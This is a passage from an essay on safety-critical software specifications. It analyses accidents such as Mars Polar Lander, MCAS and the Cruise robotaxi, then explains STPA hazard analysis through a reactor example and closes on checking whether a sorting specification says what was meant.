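The thought experiment is convincing, and it shows why proving the program correct would have been the wrong remedy. Le Lann's claim that his own approach would have caught the error is less convincing. His research group had developed a method of this kind and was applying it in industry. The engineers did ask whether the horizontal bias could overflow, and they got the answer wrong. A method that requires engineers to state a variable's range cannot stop them from giving the range that applied to Ariane 4. Le Lann does concede that adding more identical units would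 not have saved the flight.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting before it entered the atmosphere, as planned, but was never heard from again. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the lander was probably lost because its descent engines shut down too early.

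Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row.

The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. In tests the jolt of unfolding usually produced a false signal, lasting on average between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Any pulse of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to cover two readings. The software then stored "touchdown" for that leg and never cleared it. For a leg with a long enough pulse, the descent went like this:

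| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored result | May the software stop the engines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | No touchdown | No |
| Legs unfold at about 1,500 m | Contact, for two readings | Touchdown | No |
| Rest of the descent to 40 m | No contact | Touchdown | No |
| Radar detects a height of 40 m | No contact | Touchdown | Yes, and it stops them |

At 40 metres, the software checked for broken sensors by rejecting any that read "contact" at that moment. The pulse had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed. The lander would have fallen the remaining distance and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

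The engineers had written a system requirement meant to prevent this. According to JPL, it stated that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface". They later raised the height to 40 meters. When they wrote the separate specification for the flight software, they included the other requirements for touchdown sensing but left that one out. As the software specification required, the program read the sensors throughout the descent, rejected any that showed contact when the engine cut-off became active, and signaled a landing after two consecutive contact readings from any good sensor.

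A proof against the software specification would therefore have succeeded, but a proof against the system requirements should have failed, even if nobody on the project had known about the false signals. A proof has to cover every possible sequence of readings, including a short pulse at 1,500 metres followed by nothing. The only doubt is whether storing a result for later would have counted as "use", because the requirement didn't spell this out.

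Some people on the project knew about the pulses. A test of the legs revealed them on 16 June 1997, and two weeks later other engineers reviewed the touchdown code without the specialist responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired wrongly and registered nothing. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. The project had about half the budget of the previous Mars landing, much of the development staff worked 60-hour weeks, and many key technical areas each depended on a single person. An engineer testing the next lander exposed the error when he pressed the touchdown button too early. He let go of it, but the engines still cut out later, before the simulated landing.

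The explanation is inferred, because the lander sent no data during its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists several other plausible failures that nobody can rule out, such as a landing site too rough to survive. The evidence is still strong, because when engineers twice unfolded the next lander's legs at Martian temperatures, at least one leg produced a pulse long enough to stop the engines each time.

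### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died, and fire destroyed the aircraft. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift. Reversers and spoilers are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in flight over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's logic therefore released them only when the aircraft appeared to be on the ground:

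- **Ground spoilers:** both main landing-gear struts are compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots.
- **Thrust reversers:** both main struts are compressed.

The crew could not override these conditions.

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in wind, and added about 20 knots to the approach speed, as their manual advised. The tower had reported a wind from the front and right, so the pilot dipped the right wing into it. But a storm front was crossing the airport, and by then the wind was mostly from behind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The crew believed they had landed and tried to brake. The aircraft was so fast that its wings still carried much of its weight, so the left strut did not compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers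 opened only after that. The wheel brakes, which needed the wheels to be spinning, took about four seconds more because the tyres were sliding on a layer of water.

Daniel Jackson's simplified version mentions only the wheels, but the commission's report puts more emphasis on the struts. The spoilers could not open until there was weight on the wheels, but an aircraft puts weight on its wheels by opening the spoilers. This circularity mattered in a fast landing. The spoilers could also open if the wheels were spinning fast enough, but standing water prevented that.

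The program met its specification, and a proof would have confirmed this. But a better specification might not have saved the aircraft. The commission calculated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway than it had, and it covered 755 metres between the two touchdowns. If it had slowed from the first contact at the average rate it later achieved, it would have stopped 100 or 200 metres before the end of the runway, but braking would probably have been weaker at first, while the wings were still producing lift.

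The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said the design had affected their actions. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The crew could see this on their instruments and could still have climbed away for another attempt. The commission also recommended that Airbus study a way for pilots to override the logic and use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency. Such an override would bring back some of the danger the logic was meant to remove.

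### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a flight-control software function that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to improve its handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle-of-attack reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It took the reading from a single sensor. If the pilot corrected the movement with the trim switches, MCAS reset and could act again a few seconds later.

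On 28 October 2018 mechanics replaced the left sensor on a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The new sensor's readings were off by about 21 degrees, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down several times, until the crew switched off the electric trim. They flew on to Jakarta but did not report everything that had happened. The following morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain's control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and another 157 people died.

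The American aviation regulator's summary of its review, FAA (2022), begins its list of safety issues with MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands after a reset. Boeing had designed both features into MCAS, so a proof that MCAS met its specification would have succeeded for false sensor readings as well as true ones.

The specification relied on a domain assumption about pilots. Boeing's staff considered what would happen if a false reading set off MCAS repeatedly, and they discussed a redesign. According to Global News, they decided against it partly because they assumed pilots would react in time. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the tail unexpectedly, without the other alarms that a bad sensor also sets off. The pilots in the accidents had to deal with all of those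 alarms at once.

Much else went wrong besides the specification. As Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) explains, the Indonesian investigators found nine contributing factors. Maintenance staff had fitted a badly calibrated sensor, the earlier crew's report was incomplete, and neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS. The earlier crew's survival also shows that recovery was possible. But a design should not depend on every crew finding the right switch amid several misleading alarms.

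Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilot can counter with the control column. The last two changes still help if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour before stopping. She survived with severe injuries.

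Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another one. Cruise's software was supposed to pull the car over after some kinds of collision and keep it where it was after others. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and lost track of where the woman was. Pulling over was the prescribed response to the collision the software had registered.

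In this case, a proof about the part of the program that chose the response would probably have succeeded, because that part chose correctly for the input it received. The part that interpreted the sensors was wrong, and it is hard to see what specification a proof about that part would have used, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a person under a car. But engineers could have made the response depend less on the interpretation, for example by requiring the car to stay put after hitting anything that might be a person until it had positive evidence that the person was clear of it.

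California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars, and Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. It told the road-safety regulator that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A year later, Cruise admitted giving the regulator a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. By then it had resumed testing with safety drivers in a few cities, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

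### What to look for in a specification

Ariane 501 and Mars Polar Lander are the clearest of these cases. Reviews and tests missed the flaw in both, but no further failure was needed once the flight was under way. The sensors and computers worked as built, there was no crew to make a mistake, and following the specification was enough to destroy the vehicle. In the other three cases, other factors contributed. At Warsaw the crew could have abandoned the landing, the 737 MAX accidents also required a faulty sensor reading and crews who could not recover, and the Cruise car misinterpreted its sensor data. These cases are weaker evidence about specifications, but they still count as evidence because a better rule might have prevented the harm despite the other failures.

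The dangerous rules fall into a few types. One is to stop or freeze on any fault. This is safe only if the system is safe when nothing is controlling it, or if a backup that the same fault cannot affect takes over. A rocket in flight is not safe without guidance, and neither is a chemical reactor that has just received its catalyst. In one batch reactor accident, the computer responded to an alarm at that stage by leaving the valves as they were. When a specification calls for a shutdown, a reviewer should ask what the machinery will do for the next minute without any commands.

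In another type of accident, the specification treats a signal as proof of a physical state. The Mars lander's software treated a magnetic pulse as proof that a leg had touched the ground, and MCAS treated a sensor reading as proof that the nose was too high. At Warsaw, the software treated the absence of a signal from one strut as proof that the aircraft was still flying. It is useful to ask what else could produce a signal and what could prevent it. Requiring a second signal helps only if the same event does not disturb both. At Warsaw, a fast landing on a wet runway disturbed both signals by keeping weight off the struts and keeping the wheels from spinning.

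In all three accidents, the fallback had also been designed for a different emergency. Ariane's second unit was there in case a component broke, Cruise's manoeuvre was meant for a minor collision, and Boeing's reliance on the pilots assumed a tail movement with no other alarms. Each fallback would probably have worked in the emergency its designers had imagined.

Several of these rules also started as precautions. The alignment function kept running after lift-off so that a launch could still go ahead after a late hold. Mars Polar Lander's software began reading its sensors early to avoid sudden changes in processor load, which had caused trouble on other missions. At Warsaw, the crew added speed to guard against wind shear. People are reluctant to question a rule that once solved a real problem, so a specification should record the reason for each rule, and a reviewer should check that the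 reason still applies.

### Do nearly all software accidents start with the requirements?

Leveson claims that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Tony Hoare, who worked on program proof, came close to agreeing in 1996. He said that the world did not suffer much from the kind of problem his field had set out to solve, and that failures nearly always came from inadequate requirements analysis or management. Five famous accidents cannot show whether the claim is true, since most are famous partly because they illustrate it. Counts are better evidence, and three are often cited.

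Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems for its guide *Out of Control*. It traced 15 (44 per cent) mainly to the specification, 7 to changes made after the system entered service, 5 to design and implementation, 5 to operation and maintenance, and 2 to installation and commissioning. Some of the 7 later changes may also have been failures of specification, and counting them all would raise the share to 65 per cent. The sample is small and includes faults in wiring and relays as well as in software.

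Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of 134 errors on Voyager and 253 on Galileo supports Leveson more strongly. She classed an error as safety-related if it could have had hazardous effects. Of the safety-related errors in which the software did the wrong thing, 62 per cent on Voyager and 79 per cent on Galileo came from a failure to recognise or understand a requirement. But testers caught these errors before they could cause an accident.

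In 1994 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie estimated that accidents involving computers had killed about 1,100 people worldwide, give or take 1,000, by the end of 1992. He attributed 92 per cent of the deaths to problems in how people and computers interacted, 4 per cent to physical faults and 3 per cent to software errors. His count is good evidence that software errors caused few of the known deaths, but it does not show that faulty requirements caused the rest, because interaction problems can result from poor training or a tired operator as well as from a badly specified display.

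Nearly all the deaths that MacKenzie attributed to software error came from one event. In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming Iraqi missile. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by a 24-bit approximation of one tenth. The resulting error grew as the system ran, and after 100 hours it had reached a third of a second, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place. The event is hard to classify because it looks like a programming error, but the designers had not expected anyone to run the battery for so long without restarting it. A proof that modelled 24-bit arithmetic would have exposed the problem only if its specification had covered 100 hours of continuous operation.

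The Therac-25 is a better counterexample. This radiotherapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. It treated patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. Investigators, including Leveson, found two separate faults in the program.

The first fault was in the timing of two parts of the program that ran at the same time. One read what the operator typed while the other set the magnets, which took about eight seconds. If the operator typed "X-ray" by mistake and corrected it to "electron" within those eight seconds, the second part could miss the change. The machine then fired a beam of X-ray strength with its other equipment set for electrons. The second fault was in a one-byte variable. The program checked the position of the turntable that carried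 the target only if this variable was not zero. It added one to the variable on every pass through a set-up routine, and because a byte holds only 256 values, the variable returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" key at that moment, the program skipped the check.

These are ordinary implementation mistakes, and the second is the same kind of overflow as in the drug pump. An attempt to prove that the strong beam fires only when the target is in place would have failed on both, and the failure would have pointed to the faulty code. Leveson can still blame the requirements because the manufacturer produced hardly any software documentation, but this reasoning makes her claim nearly impossible to refute. If a coding mistake counts as a missing requirement whenever nobody wrote the requirement down, only well-documented projects can have implementation errors, and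 those projects are the least likely to have them.

She has a stronger argument about the Therac-25 as a system. The manufacturer had removed the independent hardware interlocks that protected patients on an earlier model, the Therac-20. The Therac-20's software had the first fault too, but its interlocks blew a fuse instead of letting the beam reach the patient. Restoring the interlocks would have guarded against both faults and others nobody had found. It would also have helped against physical faults, which are another exception to the claim. In 2025, for example, an A320 suddenly lost height, apparently because of corrupted data in a flight-control computer.

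The evidence supports a weaker claim than Leveson's. Requirements are the largest source of problems in the British count and in Lutz's, and proving the code correct would not have prevented most of them. But requirements don't account for anything close to "virtually all" of the problems in any of the three counts, and a proof would probably have prevented the overdoses at Therac-25 clinics even if the machine had no other protection.

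## Finding the hazards before writing the specification

A reviewer can judge the rules in a finished specification but will find it harder to notice a missing one, such as the rule left out of the Mars Polar Lander's software specification. Engineers can make such gaps less likely by first agreeing which losses they want to prevent. They then work out which system states could lead to those losses and turn each one into a safety constraint, a condition the whole system must meet. Finally, they write a specification strong enough to ensure that every constraint is met.

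Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards before writing the specification. It treats an accident as a loss of control, in which something failed to enforce a constraint, whether or not any part broke. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and find the scenarios that could lead to them.

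### The reactor that overheated

The batch reactor accident mentioned earlier is small enough to take through all four steps. The original account is IChemE's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, a safety newsletter that Trevor Kletz wrote for the chemical company ICI in October 1981. (IChemE is the Institution of Chemical Engineers.)

A batch reactor makes one load of a chemical at a time. In this one, at another company's plant in England, a catalyst drove a reaction that gave off heat, and a water-cooled condenser removed the heat. A computer controlled both the catalyst and the water. Its programmers had set it to respond to every fault by leaving all the controls as they were and sounding an alarm.

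One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had just begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low. The operators investigated and found that the oil wasn't low. By then the reactor had overheated, the relief valve had opened, and the contents had escaped into the atmosphere.

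Something produced a false oil signal in this accident, so Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) are not quite right when they write in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* that no component failed. But the false signal did no harm by itself, and a true one would have had the same result. The computer followed its specification, and a proof would have confirmed that it did.

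### Step 1: losses and hazards

A loss is the loss of anything the people with a stake in the system value. For the reactor, a reasonable list would be:

- **L1:** someone is killed or injured.
- **L2:** chemicals pollute the surroundings.
- **L3:** the plant is damaged or the batch is ruined.

The next task is to list the hazards that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas advise describing the state of the whole system and leaving individual parts out of it. "The water valve sticks" is therefore not a hazard but one possible cause of a hazard, and putting it on the list too early would draw attention away from other causes. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the point is to say what "unsafe" means. If the list has more than about seven to ten entries, it probably contains too much detail. Two are enough here:

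- **H1:** the reactor's contents are hotter than a stated maximum (L1, L2, L3).
- **H2:** the reactor's contents escape from the plant (L1, L2).

The wind and the distance to the nearest houses also affect how much harm an escape does, but the plant's designers control neither, so they leave both outside the system boundary.

Each hazard implies a safety constraint. The contents must stay below the maximum temperature, and they must stay inside the plant. A constraint can also cover what happens after another one has failed. If the reactor does overheat, the plant must relieve the pressure without releasing the contents. Designers could meet this constraint with a catch tank or a scrubber, for example, but not with a relief valve that discharges straight into the air, as the real plant's did.

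### Step 2: the control structure

A control structure is a map of which people and machines give commands to which others, and what information comes back. In the reactor's control structure, the operators start and stop the process through the computer, and the computer opens and closes the catalyst and water valves. Measurements return from the plant to the computer, and displays and alarms inform the operators. The map shows which commands can be sent, but those commands may not be carried out.

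Every controller, human or machine, acts on the information it holds about the thing it controls, which Leveson calls its process model. The engineers can work out what to measure by asking what each controller has to do and what it must know to do it:

| What the computer must do | What it must know | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the contents below the maximum temperature | How hot they are | Temperature in the reactor |
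| Add catalyst only when cooling is working | Whether water is flowing | Flow in the pipe, not just the command sent to the valve |
| Keep cooling until the reaction is over | Whether catalyst in the reactor can still react | Catalyst added so far, and a test that the batch is finished |

The operators need information too. They responded to the alarm by looking for the cause of the low oil level, and nothing in Kletz's account suggests that the alarm showed that the cooling was stuck at a low flow. More alarms would not necessarily have helped. IChemE describes another plant where a power failure made a computer print a long list of alarms. The designers had assumed that the operator would shut the plant down at once, but he watched the list print and wondered what to do.

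### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. This can happen in four ways: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The context matters because no engineer would include a command that was always dangerous. Opening the catalyst valve is a normal part of making a batch, but it is dangerous when there is no cooling.

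MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of lecture slides, works through the four commands the computer can give. In the table below, X is a number of seconds that the engineers must determine for their own reactor.

| Command | Dangerous if not given | Dangerous if given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | When the catalyst valve is open | – | More than X seconds after the catalyst valve opens | Before the water valve is fully open |
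| Close water valve | – | While the catalyst valve is open | Before the catalyst valve closes | – |
| Open catalyst valve | – | When the water valve is not open | More than X seconds before the water valve opens | – |
| Close catalyst valve | When the water valve is closed | – | More than X seconds after the water valve closes | Before the catalyst valve is fully closed |

A hazard should stay on the list even if a safeguard against it already exists. The reactor had a relief valve, but nobody would want the computer to depend on it.

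Each entry becomes a constraint on the computer. "The computer closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open" becomes "the computer must not close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open". Most of the ten resulting constraints are parts of one rule, that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does:

catalyst valve open ⇒ water valve open

Leveson says it is far easier to build software that operates the valves in this order than to prove afterwards that existing software does.

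However, the rule as written would not have prevented the accident. Some water was flowing, so the water valve was presumably open, but there was too little water. The catalyst had also already gone in, so its valve may have been closed again. In that case the rule would have required nothing, even though the heat comes from catalyst inside the reactor. The accident matches the entry in the top right corner of the table, where the computer stops opening the water valve before it is fully open. A short rule can cover most of a table and still miss the entry that matters, so it is worth checking the rule against every entry.

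### Step 4: scenarios

In the last step, the engineers ask how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a good command could fail to have its effect. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a controller might act dangerously: it breaks down, its rules are wrong, it receives a dangerous command from another controller, or its process model is wrong. Applied to the command to open the water valve, these questions lead to scenarios such as the following:

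- The computer loses power while it is opening the valve.
- A rule makes the computer stop opening the valve because of a fault somewhere else in the plant. This is what happened.
- An operator stops the process, and the stop command shuts off the water while catalyst is still reacting.
- The computer has told the valve to open and records the water as flowing, but the valve has stuck or something has blocked the pipe.
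- The water flows at the right rate, but dirt in the condenser keeps it from removing enough heat.

The gearbox is not in the table of commands. An analyst finds it only by asking what could interrupt the opening of the water valve and then reading the fault rule with that question in mind.

### A corrected rule

The old rule was:

any fault ⇒ hold every control and sound the alarm

A better one has to take account of the state of the reactor. Let *a* mean that the reactor contains catalyst that can still react, or is receiving some. Let *q* be the measured flow of cooling water, *n* the flow that the reaction needs at that moment, and *f* that the computer has detected a fault. The safety constraint is then:

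a ⇒ q ≥ n

The computer can keep to it by following three rules:

1. (q < n or q is unknown) ⇒ close the catalyst valve and open the water valve fully
2. (f and a) ⇒ close the catalyst valve, open the water valve fully and sound the alarm
3. (f and not a) ⇒ keep the catalyst valve closed, sound the alarm and hold every other control, except the water valve if rule 1 applies

When the false oil signal arrived, the reactor contained fresh catalyst, so both *f* and *a* were true. Under the new rules, the computer would have opened the water valve fully, and the operators could have checked the gearbox while the reactor cooled.

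The words "or *q* is unknown" cover a case that specifications often omit. Leveson gives the example of an interlock that cuts off a high-energy power source when someone opens a door. A rule for an open door and another for a closed door don't cover the case where the door's position is unknown to the controller.

These rules still depend on domain assumptions. One is that a flow of *n* removes the heat, which stops being true if the condenser gets dirty, so the computer should also respond to the temperature itself. Another is that opening the water valve fully does no harm. A chemist would have to confirm this, because in some processes too much cooling lets unreacted material build up and react violently later. And if the water supply fails while catalyst is reacting, no valve command can satisfy the constraint, so the plant would need a second supply or a way to stop the reaction.

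Kletz arrived at much the same remedy without STPA. He wanted engineers to ask exactly how the computer would respond to every deviation, such as more flow, less flow or a lost signal, and what would happen as a result. He also wanted them to consider every fault separately at every stage of operation instead of writing blanket instructions.

### When constraints conflict

The constraints this process produces can contradict each other. Leveson gives the example of an automatic door. For a door on its own, the obvious hazard is that it closes on someone. In a building, it must also let people out during a fire. On a train, another hazard is that it opens between stations. Nobody could find all three hazards by studying only the door, because two of them depend on where the door is.

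The train's designers might therefore write two constraints:

- doors open ⇒ train stopped and lined up with a platform
- emergency ⇒ passengers can open the doors

If a train stops in a tunnel and fills with smoke, the first constraint keeps the doors shut and the second requires that people can open them. No program can satisfy both, and a proof that the program meets only one of them would say nothing about the conflict. Leveson's revised constraints allow the doors to open away from a platform in an emergency, but only when the train has stopped:

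doors open ⇒ train stopped and (lined up with a platform or emergency)

emergency and train stopped ⇒ passengers can open the doors

| Train | At a platform? | Emergency? | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Either | Either | Locked |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Can open |
| Stopped | No | No | Locked |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Can open |

The designers have removed the contradiction by deciding that if a fire starts while the train is moving, passengers must stay on board until the train stops. That choice is defensible only if the train can stop quickly, somewhere people can get out, so the design must now also constrain the brakes and where the driver or computer may stop. Someone also has to define "emergency". If any passenger can declare one by pulling a handle, impatient passengers may walk onto the track, but if only the driver can, everyone may be locked in when the driver is injured.

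A failed speed sensor is harder to handle. In the reactor, the computer could treat an unknown flow as no flow, which delayed the batch. With train doors, treating an unknown speed as "moving" may trap people in a fire, but treating it as "stopped" may let them fall out. The designers therefore need a second way to tell whether the train is moving, or a crew member who can look out of the window and release the doors.

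It helps to rank the losses before such a conflict arises. For a robot designed to service the heat-resistant tiles of the Space Shuttle, Leveson ranks them in three levels, with death or the loss of the shuttle at the top and damage to the robot at the bottom. A remedy can also create new hazards. The robot's extended arm might tip it over, so one proposal was to add stabilising legs. The arm then must not extend before the legs do, and the robot must not drive off while its legs are out. Engineers have to repeat the analysis after each such change.

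Two controllers can also conflict even if each has sensible rules. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the onboard collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller had given the pilots conflicting instructions. Engineers can check the control structure for every place where two controllers command the same thing, and decide in advance which command takes priority.

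### Fault trees and failure modes analysis

Engineers had two well-established methods for analysing hazards long before STPA. In failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, they list every component, the ways each one can fail, and the effect of each failure. In a fault tree, they work backwards from the accident, asking which events could cause it and what could cause those events. They join events with "and" if all of them are needed and "or" if any one is enough. If they know how often each part fails, they can calculate how often to expect the accident.

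An FMEA of the reactor might well have listed "unnecessary alarm" as the effect of a false low reading from the oil sensor. To list "reactor overheats" instead, the analyst would have needed to know how the computer responded to faults. A fault tree for overheating would have had a branch for too little cooling, with causes such as a stuck valve or a failed pump. For the computer, many analysts would have written "software fails", a box that Leveson and Stephanopoulos call useless and misleading. The reactor's software carried out a bad rule rather than failing as a pump does.

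The calculation in a fault tree also depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose three protective devices each fail to work on one occasion in 100. If they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million occasions (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if cutting maintenance to save money would disable all three, the chance of losing them together is close to the chance that the company makes that cut. Leveson and Stephanopoulos describe a similar case at Bhopal in India, where a chemical plant had a disastrous leak. None of the plant's safety devices worked, which looked like an extraordinary coincidence until investigators considered the cuts in maintenance and staff. Estimates for single components can be badly wrong too. According to Leveson and Thomas, the maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two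 batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Fault trees need care for these reasons, but they are still useful. Pumps and sensors wear out at measurable rates, and STPA does not estimate how often that will cause an accident. An analyst can also add "computer holds the valve because of an unrelated fault" to a fault tree, though STPA has the advantage of asking questions that lead towards that entry.

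The reactor is weaker evidence for STPA than its advocates suggest. The plant had already had a HAZOP-type study, in which a team asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature deviated from its intended value. Leveson and Stephanopoulos say HAZOP rests on an inadequate model of accidents, but IChemE gives a simpler reason for this study's failure, which is that the team treated the computer as a "black box" and never learned how it worked. An STPA team that never read the fault rule could have missed the problem too.

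### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more, and took much less time and money. In some cases, analysts studied a system that had already had an accident they didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. Keeping the accident from the analysts is a good way to design a test, but Leveson and Thomas give no numbers, and Leveson invented the method and Thomas is one of its main developers.

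Leveson describes a more specific comparison on the HTV, an uncrewed Japanese spacecraft that carried cargo to the International Space Station. Engineers had already used fault trees and other methods to analyse the risk of a collision with the station to NASA's standards, and NASA had reviewed the work. Engineers from the Japanese space agency and MIT, where Leveson works, then applied STPA. They found every cause in the fault trees and others involving software and human error, though Leveson does not say how many. In another comparison, on the management of safety at NASA, STPA identified all the risks in NASA's own list and more. Leveson acknowledges that NASA's staff may have thought of the extra risks and discarded them.

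STPA's developers reported all of these comparisons, so independent tests could give a less favourable result. The comparisons support using STPA for systems in which software or people make many of the decisions, but they are not enough to justify dropping the older methods, and they do not establish how large STPA's advantage is. A longer list of scenarios is not always better, because someone has to review each one, and some may be impossible or trivial. A more convincing study would give separate teams the same documents and the same number of hours. Judges would then assess the results without knowing which method each team had used.

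### What the analysis cannot settle

Two competent teams may analyse the same system differently. Leveson writes that no tools exist for identifying hazards, and that the work takes knowledge of the field and subjective judgement. The later steps also need skill. John Thomas, co-author of the handbook, tells newcomers in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024) that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), he acknowledges that new practitioners may get stuck writing scenarios, and proposes a more formal structure that would also help reviewers find gaps.

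No team can prove that its analysis is complete. The handbook calls the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this applies only to the categories. A controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. The team may still miss some of the contexts in which these problems arise. Thomas's procedure for finding contexts goes through all combinations of the conditions that might matter. With ten yes-or-no conditions, a computer can easily list the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations for each command. But the list will leave out "a fault elsewhere in the plant" if nobody included it among the ten conditions.

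The first step also requires people to decide whose losses count, which can't be settled by analysis. Leveson says the hazards are whichever ones the people with a stake in the system agree to avoid, and no set is right or wrong. The planners of a spacecraft that was to explore an icy moon included harm to any organisms living there. The US Department of Defense requires the makers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including an accidental nuclear explosion and a deliberate launch without proper orders. The list leaves out a launch with proper orders, however many people it would kill, because that is the weapon's intended use.

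Whether the reactor's relief valve worked also depends on which losses are counted. When the valve opened, it kept the vessel from bursting but released the contents into the air. If the company counts only damage to its plant and injuries to its staff, the valve may have worked perfectly. The people living downwind would probably have counted the release as a loss.

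## Checking whether a specification says what was meant

Once engineers have agreed on safety constraints, someone has to write a formal specification that enforces them, and people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs. A specification is too weak if it allows a program to do something its writer did not want, and too strong if it rules out a program its writer would have accepted. Weakness is usually more dangerous because the proof still succeeds, whereas people tend to notice that a specification is too strong when they can't finish the proof. Preconditions are the exception, because making them too strong makes the proof easier.

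No tool can prove that a specification matches what its writer meant, because the writer's intention is not a formal statement that a tool can compare with the specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right. But people can test a specification, much as they test a program.

### A sorting specification

Regehr's faulty sorting specification is short enough to test by hand. It asks only that the output be in ascending order:

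```
for every i with 0 <= i < |output| - 1:
    output[i] <= output[i + 1]
```

Here |output| is the number of items in the output. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example and says that many newcomers to verification make this mistake. Given the list 1, 6, 7, 2, a program could return 1, 42, 100 and still meet the specification. The empty list passes too, as Regehr noted, because it has no neighbouring items to be out of order.

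The repair is a second condition:

```
multiset(output) = multiset(input)
```

A multiset is a collection in which the number of copies matters but the order does not. If the specification used ordinary sets instead, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. When the output must be sorted from smallest to largest and contain the same multiset of numbers as the input, each list of whole numbers has only one acceptable output. The empty list is then acceptable only when the input is empty.

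A correction can easily make the specification too strict. If the second condition were "output = input", no program could meet the specification for a list that was not already in order, such as 3, 1.

The repaired specification may still be too weak for another job. If a clinic sorts patient records by surname, the specification lets two patients called Jones appear in either order. That is fine for a telephone list but not for a queue in which the earlier arrival should come first.

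### Concrete examples

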